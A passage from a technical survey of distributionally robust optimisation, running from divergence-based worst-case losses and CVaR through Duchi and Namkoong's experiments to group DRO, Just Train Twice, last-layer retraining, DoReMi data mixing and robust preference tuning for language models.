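with equality if the weights that achieve it are not negative. The faulty model is wrong only on B, so its 0-1 loss has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At ρ = 1.125, its worst-case error is 0.1 + 1.5 · 0.3 = 0.55. The weights are 5.5 on B and 0.5 elsewhere, so the worst distribution puts 55% of its mass on B, compared with 40% in the real target.

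The correct model has zero loss in every cell, so its worst-case error is 0. DRO separates the two models much better than the discrepancy bounds did (0.7 and 0.6), because it uses the source labels and considers one model at a time. However, we could choose 1.125 only because we already knew the target.

### Only losses above a threshold count

Searching through all distributions near S sounds much harder than ordinary training, but the problem has an equivalent form, its dual, with just two extra numbers to optimise:

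R_ρ(h) = min { average over S of λ · f\*((ℓ − η)/λ) + λρ + η }, over λ ≥ 0 and all η.

Here ℓ is the loss on an example, and f\*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over all t. λ sets the penalty for moving away from S, and η enforces the condition that the weights average 1. Duchi and Namkoong take this formula from earlier work in optimisation. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses it to train language models.

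The dual becomes simpler for the Cressie-Read family of divergences,

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

Setting k = 2 gives the chi-square divergence. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) notes that, for k > 1, staying within the radius means that the average of w^k is at most 1 + k(k − 1)ρ. Let c be the k-th root of this limit, let k\* = k/(k − 1), and write (a)₊ for a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Deriving an upper bound on the worst-case loss takes three steps.

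1. The weights average 1, so for any number η, the average of wℓ equals η plus the average of w(ℓ − η).
2. Replacing ℓ − η by (ℓ − η)₊ removes only negative terms, so it can't lower the average.
3. Hölder's inequality, which generalises the limit on a covariance used above, says that the average of w(ℓ − η)₊ is at most c · [average of (ℓ − η)₊^k\*]^(1/k\*).

The bound holds for every η, so the best one comes from the η that makes it smallest. Duchi and Namkoong prove that this is exactly the worst-case loss:

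R_ρ(h) = min over η of { η + c · [average of (ℓ − η)₊^k\*]^(1/k\*) }.

Examples with a loss below the best η get zero weight, and above η the weight increases with the loss. Protecting against every target within the radius is therefore the same as controlling the largest losses on the source.

For the faulty model at ρ = 1.125, the best η is −0.1. Every loss is above this, so every example still has some weight, and the formula again gives 0.55. At ρ = 4.5, the best η is 0, all the weight falls on B, and the worst-case error is 100%.

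The choice of k determines how much rare errors can raise the worst-case error. Suppose a model is wrong on one source example in a thousand and ρ is 0.5. Its worst-case error is 0.9% for k = 4, 3.3% for k = 2 and 6.0% for k = 1.5.

### The worst subpopulation

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, makes the link with subpopulations explicit. For a share α, it is the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least α of the source. Such a subpopulation can't contain any example at more than 1/α times its source frequency, so the uncertainty set simply limits every weight to 1/α. The corresponding formula is

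CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) · average of (ℓ − η)₊ }.

This is the limit of the Cressie-Read formula as k goes to infinity and k\* goes to 1. The best η is the cut-off above which the highest share α of losses fall.

In the four-cell example, the worst quarter of the source for the faulty model is all of B (mass 0.1) plus a mass of 0.15 from anywhere else. The model's error rate on this quarter is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, which equals the true target error. The two match because the real target gives B a weight of 4, the largest that α = 0.25 allows. With α = 0.5, CVaR is 0.2, half the true error, and with α = 0.1 it is 1.

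Duchi and Namkoong say it is challenging to connect ρ precisely to the size of a subpopulation, but for the chi-square divergence we can find limits in both directions. To represent a subpopulation with share α of the source, we give its members a weight of 1/α and everyone else 0, so the average squared weight is 1/α. The subpopulation is within the radius ρ if 1/α is at most 1 + 2ρ. At ρ = 1.125, DRO therefore protects every subpopulation that makes up at least 31% of the source. Conversely, a radius of ½(1/α − 1) is enough to include every distribution in the CVaR set for α. For α = 0.25, that radius is 1.5.

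### When the robust model differs

If one model has the lowest losses everywhere, DRO and ERM both choose it, given enough data. The correct model in the four-cell example is such a model. Duchi and Namkoong show that the same can happen in linear regression, if the true relationship is linear and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The robust estimate may then need more data than the ERM estimate to reach the same precision.

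DRO makes a difference when no model in the hypothesis class fits every group well. Suppose a model must predict a single number for everyone, and the correct value is 0 for 90% of people and 10 for the rest. With the squared loss, ERM predicts the mean, 1. Minimising CVaR with α = 0.5 gives 2, because the worst half contains all of the smaller group and only part of the larger one. For α of 0.2 or less, the answer is 5, which gives both groups the same loss even though training uses no group labels. Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar result for groups with normally distributed noise: as α approaches zero, the estimate approaches the one with the lowest worst-group loss.

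But a high loss can also come from a mistake in the data. If the tens were typing errors, DRO would still move the prediction from 1 towards 5. Robust statistics in the older sense, which Peter Huber developed, instead aims to estimate the main distribution well despite such errors. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many of its estimators come from optimising for the best distribution in a set instead of the worst.

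### What robustness costs in data

A learner has only a sample, so it minimises the worst-case loss over reweightings of its n source examples. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, for bounded losses and a suitably limited hypothesis class, the result exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by at most a constant times

n^(−1/max(k\*, 2)),

apart from a logarithmic factor. For k = 2, k\* is also 2 and the rate is n^(−1/2), as in ordinary learning. For k = 1.5, k\* is 3 and the rate is only n^(−1/3). Reducing the excess by a factor of ten then takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 100.

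They also prove lower bounds with the same dependence on n, so no algorithm can have a better rate in general. The difficulty comes from rare errors with high loss. An error that occurs on average once in 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. Missing it changes the average loss by only 0.1 percentage points, but at ρ = 0.5 it changes the worst-case loss by 3.3 points for k = 2 and 6.0 points for k = 1.5.

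The constants in the upper bound are large. For a single fixed model with k = 2, ρ = 0.5 and 10,000 examples, Duchi and Namkoong's theorem limits the error in estimating the worst-case loss to about 3.6 with 95% confidence, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. The slow rates are also for the worst case over possible source distributions. For any one source that satisfies certain smoothness conditions, Duchi and Namkoong show that the learned parameters converge at the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

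The computation is manageable. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the dual problem is also convex. For larger datasets, Duchi and Namkoong compute the loss on every example, find the worst-case example weights by repeatedly halving an interval, and take an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss. Namkoong and Duchi's *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* describes a method whose computation per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples.

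Small batches cause a bias, because a batch of 50 contains no example from a given 1% of the data about 60% of the time. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that batches that grow in proportion to 1/α control this bias for CVaR. In its tests on MNIST and ImageNet, the algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that use all the data at every step.

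### Simulated shifts

In their first simulation, Duchi and Namkoong drew inputs with five normally distributed coordinates and used a hyperplane through the origin to separate two classes. They flipped 10% of the labels at random, trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with ρ = 0.5, and rotated the hyperplane by up to 180 degrees for the test data. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. As the rotation grew, the order reversed, and the most robust setting, k = 1.5, did best under large rotations.

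The theory explains only a small part of this improvement. A full reversal of the rule has a chi-square divergence of 3.56, and the divergence is proportional to the angle of rotation. With k = 2, a radius of 0.5 therefore covers rotations of up to about 25 degrees. Beyond 90 degrees, the original rule is wrong more often than right. The experiment used the hinge loss, which is larger for more confident errors and equals 1 for a model whose weights are all zero. The robust models may have had lower losses under large rotations partly because they were less confident, not because they classified more inputs correctly.

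The random label flips also show how cautious this form of DRO is. The ideal classifier has a 10% error rate at every input, so changing how often each input occurs would not change its overall error. But DRO can put more weight on the examples with flipped labels, which raises the classifier's worst-case error to 40% at ρ = 0.5 and k = 2. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) avoids this by averaging the loss over the possible labels of each input, then taking the worst case over inputs only. A sample seldom has several labels for the same input, so the method relies on smoothness across nearby inputs.

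The next simulation was a regression problem with a rare event. The correct value was a linear function of five inputs, except that the first input's coefficient increased by 1 when that input exceeded 1.645, which happens 5% of the time. Duchi and Namkoong trained on 2,000 examples and describe raising the coefficient by ½ for all inputs as the fully robust compromise. We can calculate the effect of this compromise from their set-up. With unlimited data, ERM would raise the coefficient by about 0.22. Leaving aside the small noise term, raising it by ½ instead lowers the average loss on the rare cases from 1.34 to 0.55 but increases the overall average from 0.086 to 0.125.

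They report that tail losses improved as ρ increased, while average performance became slightly worse. In the text they describe the tail measure as the 90th percentile of the loss, but in a caption they describe the plotted curves as losses on the rare and common groups. Only the caption seems to fit the reported improvement, because the rare cases make up 5% of the data. The 90th percentile therefore falls among the common cases, and the compromise would raise it from about 0.07 to 0.34.

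### Digits, crime rates and dog breeds

To test DRO on real images, Duchi and Namkoong replaced between 0 and 10% of the handwritten MNIST training digits with typewritten ones. They trained a linear classifier on features from LeNet, a small image network, using no information about which digits were typewritten. The table shows error rates on typewritten test digits for ERM and for DRO with k = 2 and ρ = 50.

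| Typed share of training data | All digits, ERM | All digits, DRO | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, DRO | Digit 6, ERM | Digit 6, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% | 35.63% | 38.39% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% | 21.95% | 17.03% | 21.06% | 14.27% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% | 7.97% | 7.97% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% | 1.77% | 0.39% |

DRO lowered the overall error in every row. The error on handwritten digits rose by at most 0.2 points and stayed below 1%. The gains were largest on hard digits. On the easy digit 3, DRO made no difference when the training set had no typed digits and did slightly worse when they made up 0.1% of it.

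When the training data contained no typed digits, DRO had none to give more weight to. The overall gain was about half a point, and the error on digit 6 rose by almost three points. Adding typed examples helped far more than robust training did. With ERM, adding 60 typed images of each digit (1% of the data) reduced the error from 17.35% to 6.01%.

A radius of 50 is very large and includes every subpopulation that makes up at least 1/101 of the data. It therefore covers the typed digits as a group when they are 1% of the training set, but not when they are 0.1%. DRO still helped at 0.1%, so it can reduce the error on a target outside the radius. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the effects were often modest because the typed test set was not the worst case that training guards against.

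In another experiment, Duchi and Namkoong predicted violent crime rates from 122 attributes of a community. They compared DRO with three standard ways of limiting the size of a linear model's weights, using 50 random splits into 1,800 training and 318 test communities. DRO had a similar or slightly higher median error and a much lower maximum error. As ρ increased, the median rose slowly and the maximum fell. The training and test data came from the same collection, so the experiment measured large errors but did not test distribution shift.

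The last task was to recognise 120 dog breeds from 12,000 training images, using hand-designed image features. A prediction counted as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five. DRO had 17% accuracy on its worst breed and 38% overall, compared with 3% and 28% for ERM. DRO's improvement on the breeds where ERM did worst grew until ρ reached 10 and then shrank.

DRO isn't designed to raise average accuracy, so the ten-point overall gain needs another explanation. Duchi and Namkoong suggest that DRO acted as a regulariser and reduced overfitting. The worst-case formula adds a multiple of the loss's standard deviation to its average, so DRO with a small radius penalises models with very uneven losses. Namkoong and Duchi develop a method based on this effect in *Variance-based Regularization with Convex Objectives*.

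The training setup may also have contributed to DRO's gains. Each breed had its own classifier, trained on 100 images of that breed and 11,900 of others. Ordinary training can reach a low average loss on such data by nearly always predicting "no", whereas DRO would give more weight to the breed's own images. The worst-breed gain of 14 points is not much larger than the overall gain, so only a small part of it is clearly due to protecting hard subpopulations.

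### Choosing f and ρ

Duchi and Namkoong say the most important limitation of their work is the lack of guidance on choosing the uncertainty set. They offer two heuristics. One is to sort the training examples by label value, divide them into five equal groups, and hold back 20% of each group, then train on the rest with various values of k and ρ and choose the setting with the lowest loss on the worst held-back group. The other is to collect a small extra dataset from a subpopulation on which performance is worse than average, and choose the setting that performs best on it.

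Duchi and Namkoong tried the sorting heuristic on a regression problem with two hidden groups. The slopes on two inputs were (1, 1) for 90% of the examples and (1, 0.1) for the rest. With unlimited data, ERM's second slope would be about 0.91, close to the majority's slope of 1. The sorting heuristic reduced the loss on the minority and barely raised the average loss. For comparison, they included a method that is given the groups. It did well on the minority but had a much worse average loss, and the DRO models fell between it and ERM.

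In a second version, the slope varied continuously between the two groups' slopes. The sorting heuristic was somewhat too cautious, but tuning on 100 extra examples from the midpoint gave good results at the minority end, again with little loss on average. This is encouraging, although the minority end was not very remote, since about 7% of the training examples came from the nearest tenth of the range. Neither heuristic guarantees that the real target is within the radius.

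Statistical theory does provide a radius to allow for the difference between a sample and the distribution it came from. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes the usual rules, under which the radius shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. For four cells and 1,000 examples, a 95% rule gives a radius of about 0.004 in Kullback-Leibler divergence, the k = 1 member of the Cressie-Read family. The target in the four-cell example is at 0.83, about 200 times as far away. More source data shrinks the radius but does not bring the target closer, so a radius meant for distribution shift has to stay fixed as n grows.

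Researchers are still working on better rules for choosing the radius. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) increases it until the worst-case loss is at least as large as the actual loss on a required share of validation batches. This test is sensible if the validation data resemble the target, but no such data are available when the target is unknown.

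### Inputs that the source lacks

If the source contains no examples from B or C, no reweighting can reveal the faulty model's errors, as we saw with importance weighting, so its worst-case error is zero at every radius. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) notes that the same limitation applies to every f-divergence whose f grows faster than linearly. An uncertainty set defined by such a divergence contains no distribution with mass where the source has none. DRO over such a set therefore can't prepare a model for a new scanner whose images look unlike any in the training data.

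A set based on the Wasserstein distance can include new inputs, because it measures how far probability mass has to move. Suppose neighbouring cells are one unit apart and the source has half its mass on A and half on D. Moving 0.4 from A to B and 0.4 from D to C produces the target, which is at a Wasserstein distance of 0.8 from the source. If moved examples keep their labels, the worst-case error within a radius of 0.8 is 0.6 for the faulty model and 0.4 for the correct one. The worst case now includes the faulty model's errors on B. It also penalises the correct model, because an example can move from A to C and keep the label 0, which is wrong there.

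Finding the worst distribution is also harder with the Wasserstein distance than with an f-divergence, which requires only one weight for each training example. With the Wasserstein distance, training has to search around each example for an input with a higher loss, and a deep network's loss can have many local peaks. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on the distance moved. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is large enough, each search has a single peak and is easy to solve. A large penalty corresponds to a small radius, so the efficient method provides only limited robustness.

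According to *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), Wasserstein DRO is hard to compute outside certain special cases and may lead to overly cautious decisions. The radius is also hard to choose. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes a radius from general theory as safe but possibly much too large for high-dimensional data, and proposes learning it from the data instead. Wasserstein DRO also requires choosing how to measure the distance between inputs. In photographs, a change of background can alter most of the pixels without affecting the label, while a small lesion that does affect it may occupy only a few.

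## Does distributionally robust optimisation help deep networks?

Duchi and Namkoong's image experiments trained linear classifiers on fixed features. When a deep network learns its own features, DRO can produce almost the same model as ERM, partly because of how classification counts errors and partly because large networks can fit every training example.

### When the worst case agrees with the average

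With the 0-1 loss, every error costs the same, so the worst distribution in an f-divergence ball gives every error the same extra weight. A model's worst-case error then depends only on its ordinary error rate e. For the chi-square divergence it is

e + √(2ρ · e(1 − e)),

up to a maximum of 1. At ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.4 for a model with 10% errors and 0.6 for one with 20%. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that worst-case and average error rank models in the same order for any f-divergence, as long as the worst-case error is below 1.

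Suppose ten clinics each supply a tenth of the source images. One model gets every image from one clinic wrong and makes no other errors. Another gets 10% of the images from each clinic wrong. Both have a worst-case error of 0.4, although the first model is useless at one clinic.

Networks are trained on a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 70% of the source examples with a certain input have label 1 and the rest have label 0. If a model predicted 0, the examples with label 1 would have the higher loss, so DRO's worst-case weighting would give them even more weight. Switching the prediction to 1 would therefore lower the worst-case loss. Hu and colleagues proved that, if the hypothesis class contains every function, DRO has a solution that predicts the most common source label at every input, as ERM does.

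For the smaller hypothesis classes used in practice, Hu and colleagues showed that in two-class problems any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. This holds for deep networks too. A steeper loss can change which errors a model of limited capacity makes, so DRO need not match ERM exactly. DRO helped Duchi and Namkoong's linear classifiers on typewritten digits, but it also makes training more sensitive to outliers.

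Hu and colleagues recommend dividing the training examples into groups and letting only the proportions of the groups change. In the clinic example, this would reveal the first model's 100% error at one clinic. They ran 12 tests with linear models and measured the worst-case error over changes in group proportions. Grouped DRO is designed to minimise this error, so it is unsurprising that it did best in 11 tests and practically tied with ERM in the other. Ungrouped DRO did worse than ERM in nine. On a letter-recognition task with the classes as groups, grouped DRO lowered the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

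### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to deep networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In their method, group DRO, the uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups in the training data. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest average loss, so group DRO trains the model to minimise the largest of the groups' average training losses.

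In Waterbirds and CelebA, each group combines a label with an attribute that is correlated with it in the training data. Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. Its smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

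The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it multiplies every weight by exp(ν · R_g(h)), where ν is a small step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and ν is 0.1. The factors are 1.020 and 1.127, so the new weights are 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the second group's weight would reach 0.73. In practice, the model improves on that group as its weight grows, and the weights stop changing when the losses are equal. Sagawa and colleagues estimate the losses from small batches, and training takes less than 5% longer than ERM.

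They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 in three ways: with standard settings until it fitted the training data, with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and with early stopping after a few passes through the data. The table shows test accuracy.

| Dataset | Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
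| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO and ERM both classified at least 99.9% of every training group correctly. A network with zero loss on every training example has zero loss on every group, so it minimises both objectives. The errors on rare groups appear only on new images, which group DRO's objective does not include. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was the same as ERM's on CelebA but 17 points higher on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly.

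The strong penalty was 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. It prevented the network from fitting every training example, so higher accuracy on some examples meant lower accuracy on others. ERM fitted the rare groups poorly, with a worst-group training accuracy of only 35.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation alone therefore lowered worst-group accuracy, and the large gains came from combining it with group DRO.

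Small groups are also easier to overfit. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the smallest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, and 0.03 to that of the largest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

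Sampling every group equally often achieved much of the same benefit on Waterbirds and CelebA. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Group DRO had a clearer advantage on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

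### Why the weights can stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to any method that trains on a weighted average of the example losses, even if the weights change at every step. This includes importance weighting, group DRO and most other forms of DRO.

Their argument is simplest for a linear model trained with the squared loss that has more parameters than training examples. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so training only adds multiples of the training inputs to the starting parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, training can reach exactly one set of parameters that fits every example.

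Consider a linear model whose parameters start at zero, trained on the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with labels 1 and −1. Many parameter vectors fit both labels, including (1, −1, 0) and (2, 0, −1), but only (1, −1, 0) is a linear combination of the two inputs. Training that reaches zero loss therefore ends at (1, −1, 0) whether the examples have equal weights or one has 99 times the weight of the other, and the weights affect only the path the parameters take to get there.

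Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. With the logistic loss, a linear model's parameters grow without limit, but under mild conditions their direction approaches the same maximum-margin classifier however the training examples are weighted. A weak penalty doesn't help either. For wide networks and the squared loss, if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a constant times √ε. A penalty must therefore be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data, which agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' results.

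The theory assumes training continues indefinitely, and real networks are neither linear nor extremely wide. The 17-point difference on Waterbirds shows that the weights can still matter in a network that fits its training data. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps on easier tasks but note that reweighting has rarely beaten ERM by much on realistic benchmarks. They suggest more data, better pretraining, or loss functions that give small groups larger margins.

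### Training twice without group labels

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, uses a model's errors instead:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on the full training set, with each of those examples repeated several times.

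JTT's early network tends to learn the easy association, such as water with waterbirds, so many of its errors come from groups where the association fails. On Waterbirds, it misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, a group that made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the errors. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% with ERM to 86.7% on Waterbirds, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four datasets, it closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO.

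CVaR also gives more weight to high losses without using group labels, but its worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the examples with the highest losses constantly change. JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% when they updated its list of errors every 50 passes, but only 77.1% when they updated it every 10. They don't have a theory of why a fixed list works better.

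JTT still needs group labels on a validation set to choose its settings, including how long to train the first network. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. CVaR, tuned the same way, fell to 62.0% and 36.1%. The validation set can be small, since JTT scored 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled images, but it scored only 76.0% with half as many. Someone also has to know which groups matter before labelling any images.

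### Refitting the last layer

If people must label some examples by group anyway, they can also train on them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR trains a network with ERM, discards the last layer, and fits a new one to a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The other layers stay fixed, so the second stage is a logistic regression.

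DFR can work because networks trained with ERM often learn the features they need but rely too much on spurious ones. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could evidently recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

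The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
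| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

DFR roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, where it is three points behind. It needs no group labels for the training set, but it uses validation group labels both to fit the last layer and to choose its one hyperparameter. Differences of a point or two mean little here, since ERM's reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 60.0% to 74.9% across papers.

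These results suggest that much of group DRO's benefit comes from changing how the network uses its features, which doesn't require retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite later work in which ERM's features were about as good as those from group DRO. Refitting the last layer on the original training images gave much worse results, so it needs data that the network hasn't already fitted. Nguyen (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, where training the features and the last layer on separate parts of the data compared well with both group DRO and JTT.

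Refitting the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned. In one artificial test, each image combined a simple handwritten digit with a car or truck, and the digit predicted the label perfectly during training. The network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to classify them well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it could improve performance on the worst group but remained susceptible to misleading correlations.

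### Adding unlabelled target data

Group DRO doesn't use target data, while the adaptation methods in earlier sections rely on having enough of it. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its uncertainty set is centred on the observed target inputs and allows for uncertainty about both the inputs and their labels.

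Suppose there are K labelled sources, and S_k(y | x) is the labelling rule estimated from source k. The method assumes that the target's rule is a mixture of these,

T(y | x) = Σ q_k · S_k(y | x),

with weights q_k that add up to 1 and stay within a chosen distance of equal weights. The target inputs may also differ from the observed ones, but only by a limited distance in feature space. Kim and colleagues first train a network on all the source data and fix its features. They then train a new classifier by repeating three steps:

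1. Move the features of a target input a short distance in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.
2. Increase the weights of the labelling rules on which the classifier has the highest loss, much as group DRO does with groups.
3. Update the classifier to reduce its loss on the moved features, using the mixture of rules as the label.

For example, if two rules give a photograph a 90% and a 30% chance of showing a waterbird, equal weights produce a label of 60%. Raising the second rule's weight to 0.75 lowers the label to 45%. The classifier thus learns to avoid predictions that would have a very high loss if one of the rules were right. However, if every rule is wrong about an input, every mixture of them is also wrong.

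All the experiments had only one real source. Kim and colleagues created ten artificial sources by drawing random samples from it, each a fifth of its size. The table shows target accuracy on digits with only ten unlabelled target images per class. For these results, their method starts from STAR, an existing adaptation method. The fourth column gives the best accuracy among seven competing methods, including STAR.

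| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Best competitor | Kim and colleagues | Same, tuned without target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | 59.6% | 61.2% | 66.8% | 91.3% | 85.1% |
| MNIST → USPS | 63.4% | 74.3% | 85.4% | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| USPS → MNIST | 60.4% | 51.1% | 87.0% | 93.0% | 87.6% |

The researchers chose every method's settings using ten labelled target images per class, as many as there were unlabelled ones, so the last column is the fairer guide to unsupervised adaptation. The results in that column beat the best competitor, whose settings did depend on target labels, by 18 points on the first task but by less than one on the third.

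To test the new method on spurious correlations, Kim and colleagues used three groups as the source and the fourth as the target. On Waterbirds, source-only training reached 48.4% accuracy on the fourth group, while the new method reached 87.3% with target labels for tuning and 83.3% without them. On CelebA, source-only training reached 35.5%, and the new method reached 85.0% with those labels and 76.0% without. DANN did worse than source-only training on both datasets, with 35.8% on Waterbirds and 23.5% on CelebA. On Colored MNIST, where colour is the misleading clue, the new method reached only 7.5%.

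These gains are hard to interpret. Each target is a single group, so all its images have the same label, and a model that always predicted this label would score 100%. The method may have learned to recognise waterbirds on land, or it may just predict "waterbird" more often. Random samples from one source are also very similar. For Waterbirds, each sample of some 950 images should contain about 37 landbirds on water, usually give or take six. It isn't obvious how mixing the similar rules learned from these samples could correct for a group missing from all of them.

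### Choosing text for language models

Developers of language models have to choose what proportion of the training data comes from each domain, such as web pages, books or computer code. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) applies group DRO to this choice. According to *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025), DoReMi trains a small model of 280 million parameters while shifting weight towards domains where the model's loss is high compared with that of a reference model. Developers then use the average weights over this training run as the proportions for the full-sized model.

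The comparison with a reference model matters because some text is inherently harder to predict. Suppose the small model has a loss of 3.0 on one domain and 2.0 on another, and the reference model has losses of 2.9 and 1.5. The second domain gets more weight because its excess loss is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the first.

The interpolation problem should be less severe in pretraining, because a model usually trains on each text only once and its loss stays well above zero. But a single pass also makes the loss on each domain noisy. According to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), it is so noisy that the domain weights can oscillate. The small model may need to train on a large part of the corpus before they settle, which takes a great deal of compute.

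Many recent methods don't use a worst case. *LinMix* (2026) belongs to a family that fits a formula to predict a model's performance from its data mixture, then picks the mixture with the best prediction. *LinMix* also points out that under any weighting method, a small domain can gain a much larger share only by repeating its text, which brings diminishing returns after a few passes. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) defines the goal as the best performance on a held-out evaluation set. Developers who can measure that performance directly have less reason to prepare for an unknown target.

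### Preference tuning

The target is less certain when developers tune a model to people's preferences, since its users may want different things from the people who supplied the data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference model. Several groups have replaced DPO's average loss with a worst-case loss.

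*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects against changes in the prompts, using an uncertainty set based on total variation. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) developed two robust versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), one using the Wasserstein distance and the other the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They report substantial improvements over ordinary DPO when preferences shift. *TPO* (2026) covers changes in user groups, prompts and preferences together, and describes its results as "superior or competitive" compared with DPO and earlier robust versions.

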